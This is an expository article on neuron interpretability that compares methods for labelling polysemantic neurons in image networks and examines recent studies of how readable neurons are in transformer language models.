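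For example, suppose two features compete for one dimension, and ignoring them adds 3 and 1 to the loss. If each loss falls in proportion to capacity, every bit of capacity is worth three times as much to the first feature, which takes the whole dimension. Now suppose the losses are

3(1 − C₁)² and (1 − C₂)²

where C₁ and C₂ are the two capacities. The benefit of extra capacity now shrinks as a feature receives more of it. The best division is C₁ = 0.75 and C₂ = 0.25, because at that point a little more capacity would help both features equally.

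These losses are invented, but Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a small network and found how the division among features depends on their importance and rarity. Cammarata's squeezed layer fits this theory if what all curves have in common is important enough to get its own neuron and the differences between their angles don't matter. A shortage of neurons can therefore produce either broad neurons or mixed ones.

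Mixtures can also arise when neurons are plentiful. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarizes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random initial weights can be enough to produce them. By chance, a neuron may start out responding slightly to two unrelated features. If both responses are useful, training can strengthen both.

Two features can easily share a neuron by chance. If 50 features were each assigned at random to one of mixed4e's 832 neurons, each of the 1,225 pairs of features would have a 1 in 832 chance of sharing a neuron. We should therefore expect about 1.5 shared pairs. The chance of at least one is nearly four in five, even though the layer has more than 16 neurons per feature. Real training isn't this random, since it can move a feature to a free neuron or spread it over several.

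Widening the layer would help distinguish chance from shortage. With 1,664 neurons, the expected number of chance pairs falls by half, to about 0.7. Sharing caused by a shortage should stop once there are enough neurons for every useful feature, although nobody knows how many that is. Counting the unexplained mixtures at each size of Cammarata's networks would show whether they follow either pattern.

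Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so copies of InceptionV1 trained from different random weights should contain different mixtures. If cats and car fronts share a neuron in most of the copies, neither chance nor a shortage of neurons explains the pairing, and the two probably have something in common that the network uses.

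## How much of a neuron's behaviour one label captures

Researchers need a label for a neuron before they can interpret its weights, but a correct label can still leave out much of what excites the neuron. Several research groups have written programs that choose and score labels, and the scores help show how much the labels leave out.

### Network Dissection's labelling rule

Network Dissection, the method Zhou and colleagues used in their rotation test, needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. The researchers merged several existing collections into one with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can count towards several concepts, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

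The method labels a neuron in four steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge the neuron's grid to the size of the image, and mark the regions above that level.
3. Compare the marked regions with the regions for each concept, using the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector of that concept.

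The score is

IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

Suppose a neuron is strongly active over 100 units of area in the whole collection, 60 of them on cats and 40 on cars. Cats cover 300 units in all, so the neuron's regions and the cats together cover 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 units, and the IoU for "cat" is 60/340, or 0.18. If cars cover 200 units, the IoU for "car" is 40/260, or 0.15. Both scores are well above 0.04, but the method keeps only the higher one and labels the neuron "cat", although 40 percent of its strong activity is on cars.

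The label "cat or car" would cover all of that activity, but its IoU would be only 100/500, or 0.20, because the denominator also includes places where a concept is present and the neuron is inactive. Adding cars to the label adds 160 units of those. IoU may therefore rise only slightly even when the new label covers a much larger share of the neuron's activity.

The cut-off is also lenient. If a neuron and a concept each cover 100 units, an overlap of 8 gives an IoU of 8/192, which is just enough to pass, even though 92 percent of the neuron's strong activity falls outside the concept. Zhou and colleagues used the rule mainly to compare whole networks, and changing the cut-off did not change how the networks ranked. That is a good reason to trust the comparisons, but it doesn't show that a label such as "cat" fully describes any one neuron.

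The researchers also asked people whether the labels fitted the images that most excited each neuron. The labels fitted best in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and less well in lower layers, especially for textures. Sometimes the program and the people chose different kinds of word. For one neuron the program chose "chequered" and people chose "windows", while for another it chose "crosswalk" and people chose "horizontal lines". The disagreement over neuron 4e:55 is similar, with one side naming objects and the other a shape.

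### Labels that combine several concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the rule to formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The program starts with single concepts, then at each step adds one more and keeps the ten best formulas. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained to recognize places.

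The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 percent. Neuron 106 had the single-concept label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its longer formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excluded football fields. Single-concept labels also obscured differences between neurons, since 15 neurons shared the label "pool table" and 12 shared "house". With three concepts, 97 percent of the formulas were unique to one neuron.

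Part of the improvement is automatic, because a formula that may use up to ten concepts can still use just one if the others don't help. Even the longer formulas left considerable behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, errors by the neurons, or concepts nobody had marked in the images.

They then inspected 128 random neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged 40, or 31 percent, to be polysemantic, such as one that responded to operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. Another 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated, although the images shared a visible pattern. For example, the three things in the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" all have vertical rails, a concept missing from the vocabulary. Someone who read only the formulas might have called 68 neurons, or 53 percent, polysemantic.

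Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change the network's answers. The layer they studied feeds the output directly, so each weight shows how much a neuron counts towards a category. One neuron with a large weight towards "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Turning the water in a picture blue changed the network's answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". The same edit also changed the answers of three other networks, two of them to "grotto".

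A neuron with a large weight towards "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The other networks didn't make this mistake, so it seems peculiar to the one the researchers had studied. It couldn't have been predicted from a label that covered only clean rooms.

These are chosen examples, and the effect can depend on the size and position of the pasted piece. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. Still, predicting an odd mistake in advance is harder than describing images that have already activated a neuron.

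### Labels written by language models

Newer methods don't need people to mark regions in images. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called Describe-and-Dissect. One model captions the images that most excite a neuron, including close crops of the active regions. A language model then summarizes what the captions have in common and proposes five labels. An image generator makes ten pictures for each label, and the program chooses a label mainly by how strongly that label's pictures excite the neuron.

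The generated pictures help to separate the labelled feature from things that happen to appear with it in photographs. If a neuron detects water and its top photographs all show boats on water, pictures made from the label "boat" may include boats on dry land, which shouldn't activate the neuron.

Bai and colleagues had people rate neuron labels from 1 to 5. For ResNet-50, the average was 4.15 for Describe-and-Dissect and 3.14 for Network Dissection. The raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, so a label that missed every weaker response could still get a 5. The researchers also considered scoring labels by their similarity to descriptions written by other people, but rejected the idea after finding that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any real method. They also show that Describe-and-Dissect can return several labels for a polysemantic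 neuron.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a label over repeated rounds. The program starts with ten ImageNet categories, five that excite the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new label based on their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader label to summarize the best three, and the program keeps whichever label has the highest score.

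The main test of these labels measures how often a picture generated from the label excites the neuron more than a random photograph does. This probability, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. LINE averaged 0.95 and Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.76, although a bug lowered Describe-and-Dissect's score for some networks.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked the labels against real photographs. They used SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to estimate how well a label fits each photograph, then calculated the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods, but it was only about 0.05, which corresponds to about 0.2 percent of the variation in activation. Describe-and-Dissect came second with 0.04, despite having the lowest AUC. SigLIP's estimates are rough, so even a perfect label would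 score below 1.

The two measures can differ because the AUC measures only whether pictures that fit the label excite the neuron, and is a poor measure of what else excites it. The table uses invented activations for a neuron like 4e:55, and each label predicts 1 for photographs that fit it and 0 for the rest.

| Photograph | Activation | "Cat" | "Cat or car" | "V shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
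| Car front | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flame | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with activation | | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

All three labels have a perfect AUC, because every photograph that fits a label excites the neuron more than every photograph that doesn't. Only the correlation shows that "cat" leaves out the car, the fox and the flame.

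LINE's search can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. Neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on places responded to pool tables with a score of 0.88 and to dumbbells with 0.72. The language model generated "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label, even though it leaves out pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that for polysemantic neurons the program may follow one search path and neglect the others.

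The researchers also tried joining the three best labels for each neuron. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the AUC rose only from 0.97 to 0.98, but the correlation rose from about 0.06 to 0.10. This suggests that single labels missed real responses. They kept the single label as their main method because joined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Comparing images that excite a neuron with similar ones that don't

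A photograph usually contains several things that could explain a neuron's response. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that detects cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a program that labels the neuron using only the photographs that activate it most may choose "cat".

Their program takes the 30 images that most excite a neuron. It pairs each with the most similar image whose activation is below the neuron's average. A model that reads images can then propose labels for what the first set contains and the second lacks. To choose among the labels, the program uses CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers of length 1. If p is the list for the exciting image and q the list for its partner, the program calculates

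p − γ(p · q)q

where γ sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose the first number stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), and a cat alone (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" fits the exciting image better. With γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), and with γ = 0.5 it is (0.6, 0.4), so "carton" wins in both cases.

Removing too much can make the label wrong. One unit responded to elephants, and its partner images showed other animals in the same habitat. With γ = 1, the program removed what the animals had in common and chose "elephant tree", a plant, but with γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

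Bouanani and colleagues scored the labels in three ways. For ResNet-50, pictures generated from the labels activated a neuron to 34 percent of its maximum on average, compared with 31 percent for an older method. Adding the labels proposed from paired images raised this to 41 percent. The average AUC across four networks, two of them sparse autoencoders, rose from 0.87 to 0.90. On held-out photographs, the correlation for ResNet-50 was about 0.22 to 0.23. This was higher than LINE's, but they tested the 200 neurons with the highest average activation, which may be easier to label.

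The program averages the results for all 30 images before choosing a label, which works better for a neuron that responds to one feature than for one that responds to several. Bouanani and colleagues cite an earlier method, FALCON, whose developers found that many neurons respond to several distinct concepts and that only about 20 percent met their standard for being explainable.

The pairing could still help with 4e:55. If the neuron detects V shapes, the partners of its cat photographs should often be round-faced cats. If it responds to cats in general, few cats should have activations low enough to qualify as partners, so the partners should mostly be other animals.

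### Moderate activations

Network Dissection ignores the weakest 99.5 percent of activations, and the other labelling programs also rely mainly on strong ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top images, which don't reliably predict them.

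They propose describing a neuron by a weighted list of concepts, such as

predicted activation = 4 × cat + 3 × car + 1 × fur

With these invented weights, a furry cat should produce 5, a car 3 and a fur coat 1. The researchers score the list by how well it predicts activations on images the program hasn't seen. When Bouanani and colleagues compared labelling methods, this one gave the highest correlation in all four networks, about 0.25 for ResNet-50. It did less well at finding labels whose pictures strongly excite a neuron.

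A weighted list of labels describes a polysemantic neuron more accurately than a single label does, but the weights between neurons are still hard to interpret because each one could represent several connections.

### The image set and the vocabulary

A program can't assign a label that its vocabulary lacks, or detect a response that no image in its collection produces. Network Dissection couldn't label 4e:55 "V shape" unless someone had marked V shapes in the images. LINE can generate new labels, and on average 25 percent of its final labels were not in its starting list. However, its image generator sometimes couldn't draw abstract labels such as "weighted axis", so a correct label could get a low score.

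The choice of images can also produce a label that has nothing to do with the network's task. Bai and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite pictures into ten kinds of land cover. They labelled its neurons using a collection of images that also included ordinary photographs. Describe-and-Dissect gave fishing-related labels to 42 percent of the neurons in one layer. When they deleted all these neurons, accuracy did not change for any kind of land cover. The neurons may respond to photographs of fishing but hardly ever to satellite pictures, in which case the labels are accurate for the collection but irrelevant to classifying land cover.

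Another 30 percent of the neurons had the labels "pink" or "purple". Deleting them reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. Neither colour sounds much more useful for recognizing forests and pastures than fishing does, so the labels didn't show which group the network depended on.

### What happens when researchers delete a neuron

A label describes what goes into a neuron. To find out how much the network uses what comes out, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one neuron's activation to zero for every image and measured how much worse the network became. They compared this damage with the neuron's class selectivity:

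selectivity = (highest category average − average of the others) / (highest category average + average of the others)

A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. Selectivity is 1 if only one category excites the neuron and 0 if all categories excite it equally.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a plain-language account, concludes that clearly labelled neurons, such as "cat neurons", are no more important than confusing ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so deleting selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none.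 There was also no sign that selective neurons mattered more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that a neuron can be easy to label and unimportant. It is weaker evidence about polysemantic neurons, because selectivity doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to a single feature. A curve detector that responds equally to all categories has a selectivity of 0, although its label is clear. In a network with ten categories, a neuron might average 6 for cats, 6 for cars and 0 for the other eight. Its average over the nine categories other than cats is 0.67, so its selectivity is 5.33/6.67, or 0.8, which is high for a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for categories, not for features, and that their results might not carry over.

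Overall accuracy can also hide a neuron's effect on particular categories. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category lowers the average over 365 categories by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, deleting that neuron alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

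Selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected category well but overall damage poorly, so the two deletion studies are compatible. Some of the largest drops may be due to chance, since the researchers picked the worst of 365 categories and had 200 test images for each.

Deleting one neuron can also fail to reveal its contribution when other neurons carry the same information. Selectivity studies that relied on deletion reached conflicting results, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such redundancy may be one reason. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need to learn selective neurons, and that in some cases learning them makes performance worse. This finding is about what networks need to learn in general, so it doesn't show that a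 selective neuron in a trained network has no effect.

### Labels as hypotheses

Deletion also provides some of the best evidence for labels, because the categories that the network then recognizes less well often match the deleted neuron's label. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues deleted a neuron that responds to waterfalls, the network became worse at recognizing waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Deleting a neuron labelled "trade signs on a white background" made it worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, and the label suggests what these seemingly unrelated categories have in common.

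Editing images is a similar way to check what excites a neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to almost zero. In other cases the generator failed to remove the object or changed something else, so a person still had to inspect the results.

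A label is useful as a hypothesis about new images if researchers test it on images they didn't use to choose it. A program that tries thousands of words will find some that fit the original images by chance, and those words should fit new images less well. The test also has to include images that activate the neuron only moderately or weakly.

Researchers could test two labels for 4e:55, "cat or car front" and "V shape", by repeating the blind sorting that Cammarata did for a curve detector, this time judging how well each label fits new photographs. If "V shape" predicted the neuron's activations better, it would be the better label, even if both fit the top photographs equally well. If a weighted list of cats, cars and pointed shapes predicted the activations clearly better than either label, neither label would be enough.

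## Whether the image-network cases carry over to language models

Neuron 4e:55 belongs to a network that classifies photographs, but cases like it also changed how researchers study language models. Shone and Dunlap attribute the move away from studying neurons in language models to three observations: neurons activate on many unrelated inputs (citing *Zoom In* among other works), representations seem to change from layer to layer, and some tasks, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons that represent one clean feature seemed rare in large language models.

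The first attempts to label these neurons went badly. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a matching count for GPT-2, an early language model, where 5,203 of 307,000 neurons had explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their activations. Most researchers turned to learned directions instead, usually from sparse autoencoders.

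Some researchers kept working on neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata's essay in October made the question prominent again, and several studies followed in November.

### Gates and a shared running sum

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its results to it, so all the layers share one running sum. InceptionV1 has no such sum, so each module receives only the previous module's channels.

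The neurons also work differently. In the Qwen and Llama families of models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called gate and up, and computes

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The values below are invented.

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
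| 4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

A gated neuron's gate controls whether it is active, and its up value sets the sign of its activation. Unlike 4e:55, whose ReLU discards negative sums, a gated neuron passes on strong negative activations, so its positive and negative activations can both serve a function.

The next step is also specific to transformers. The neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the output vector is w, the neuron adds 7.9w in the first row of the table and subtracts 7.9w in the second.

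### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These figures count poles, not neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole (0.9 × 0.9). Such a neuron could still have unrelated functions for positive and negative activations, and the audit would count both poles as clean. The three groups also add up to about 100 percent, so there is no group for poles known to mix unrelated things. Any such poles must be among those not yet understood, or have a label broad enough to cover the whole mixture.

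Cammarata's warning about thresholds applies to these percentages. They also vary with depth and with choices such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. When Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely and considered strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

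The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore doesn't measure how much cleaner language models have become, because the two figures come from different models and different methods. The older figure comes from testing how well explanations predict activations, while the newer one depends on judging what a pole's jobs are. Repeating the audit on GPT-2 would help separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

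### How many neurons one token needs

Tigges and colleagues took a measurement that depends less on judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent.

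If weak activations hardly affect the predictions, a label can ignore them without missing much that the model uses. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of their activations. But Oikarinen and Weng had reported that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's effect in image networks. The two kinds of network may differ here, or the studies may have defined "highest" differently.

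But even when only a few neurons are needed, unrelated features may share them. Superposition also works best when few features are present at a time, so a small set of active neurons is compatible with it.

inneratom-ai tested whether the result holds in other models. That study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no experts and every token passes through all the neurons. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

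| Dense family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

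Even the lowest of those Gemma shares is well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because their figure excludes the neurons in a shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Counting those neurons raises the share they kept to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent.

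The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose it sends one expert only place names. A neuron there that would respond equally to "Denver" and "bicycle" never receives "bicycle", so its strongest activations all come from places. The unused response to "bicycle" does no harm in that model, but dense models and InceptionV1 have no router to keep such inputs away from a neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. So far, inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

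These results are a good reason not to generalize from the 7.8 percent figure. They are weaker evidence that neurons are unreadable, because each neuron could still have a clear label even if a model needed 286,000 of them for one token. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent claim.

### Describing neurons and predicting them

Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions. They traced which earlier parts of the model excite a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes" with similar roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect.

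They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so this could be a chain like the one from "iy" to "diy", but the spelling alone doesn't show how the neuron acquired the second mode.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked the descriptions in three ways:

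- A model used the description to judge whether a passage would excite the neuron. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best.
- Agents used the description to write text that excited the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

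The first test is lenient. If half of the passages excited the neuron and the model never mislabeled a random one as exciting, 95 percent accuracy would mean that it missed one in ten of the exciting passages. A description can also pass by listing unrelated things, so passing doesn't show that the neuron is pure. For example, "Colorado or tornadoes" would predict the neuron's activity better than "Colorado".

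The third test shows that the description names something that excites the neuron. But the new text, like an optimized image, is an extreme case, so it provides little evidence about the neuron's other responses.

None of the three figures shows that neurons are easier to describe than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for a random direction also resembled one another, so a fair comparison would put random directions through the same procedure. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' roles, but the 95 percent figure compares text that excites a neuron with random text.

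Some of these checks are easier for text than for photographs. A program can search millions of passages for the letters "iy", whereas someone has to look at a photograph and decide whether it contains a V. Agents can also change one word of a sentence and keep the rest, while rounding off a cat's head changes much else about the cat. But judging whether two meanings are related is no easier in text. Tigges and colleagues make this point, so they describe neurons mainly by their role in the model and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary.

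### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs, using a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

That figure is not an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in the sense used for 4e:55. One of their examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer John. Password cracking and the Bible look as unrelated as cats and cars, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

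The network's design makes this kind of agreement more likely. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so inputs can change only its strength and sign. A neuron that fires for ten unrelated reasons still adds a multiple of the same vector each time. That vector could combine two unrelated concepts, so the finding that it rarely does is informative. But a neuron with one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative would also pass the test, because it never performs both at once.

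Channel 55 of mixed4e also has fixed outgoing weights, but they lead to neurons in the next module that need labels of their own. Only the last layer of InceptionV1 feeds the categories directly. By contrast, every layer of a transformer adds to the same stream, which the model finally turns into words, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

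A neuron with one clear output can still cause errors if its inputs are mixed. Someone who looked only at what Mu and Andreas's "clean room" neuron added to the network's output would have had no reason to suspect that igloos also excite it.

Single neurons also did better on the output side in Shone and Dunlap's practical tests. Their second article reports that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

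### Where a language model might run out of room

Superposition could also occur in language models without affecting their neurons much. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need to save room is greater. Linsefors argues that using it in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more room than superposition saved. Splitting a model's weights into working parts also yielded fewer parts than there are neurons.

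This prediction applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, and it rests partly on toy models. If it is right, we could infer little about InceptionV1 from pure neurons in a language model, because InceptionV1 has no shared stream to hold the overlapping features. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fit the distinction, because the compressed vector in their first experiments, like the residual stream, had no ReLU applied to its entries.

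### Objections to the essay

The best-known critics responded in October, before the November studies appeared. MIT Technology Review reported their objections in an article that *Media Monitor* summarizes. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far.

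"Hunch" is close to Cammarata's own term, "working hypothesis", and the November studies have added measurements, but these don't answer Hilton's objection. The summary gives no method for the 0.01 percent figure, so it is better read as a judgement than a measurement. It could still be roughly right even if 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, because labels for two layers of 10,000 neurons each would leave the interactions between 100 million pairs of neurons to explain.
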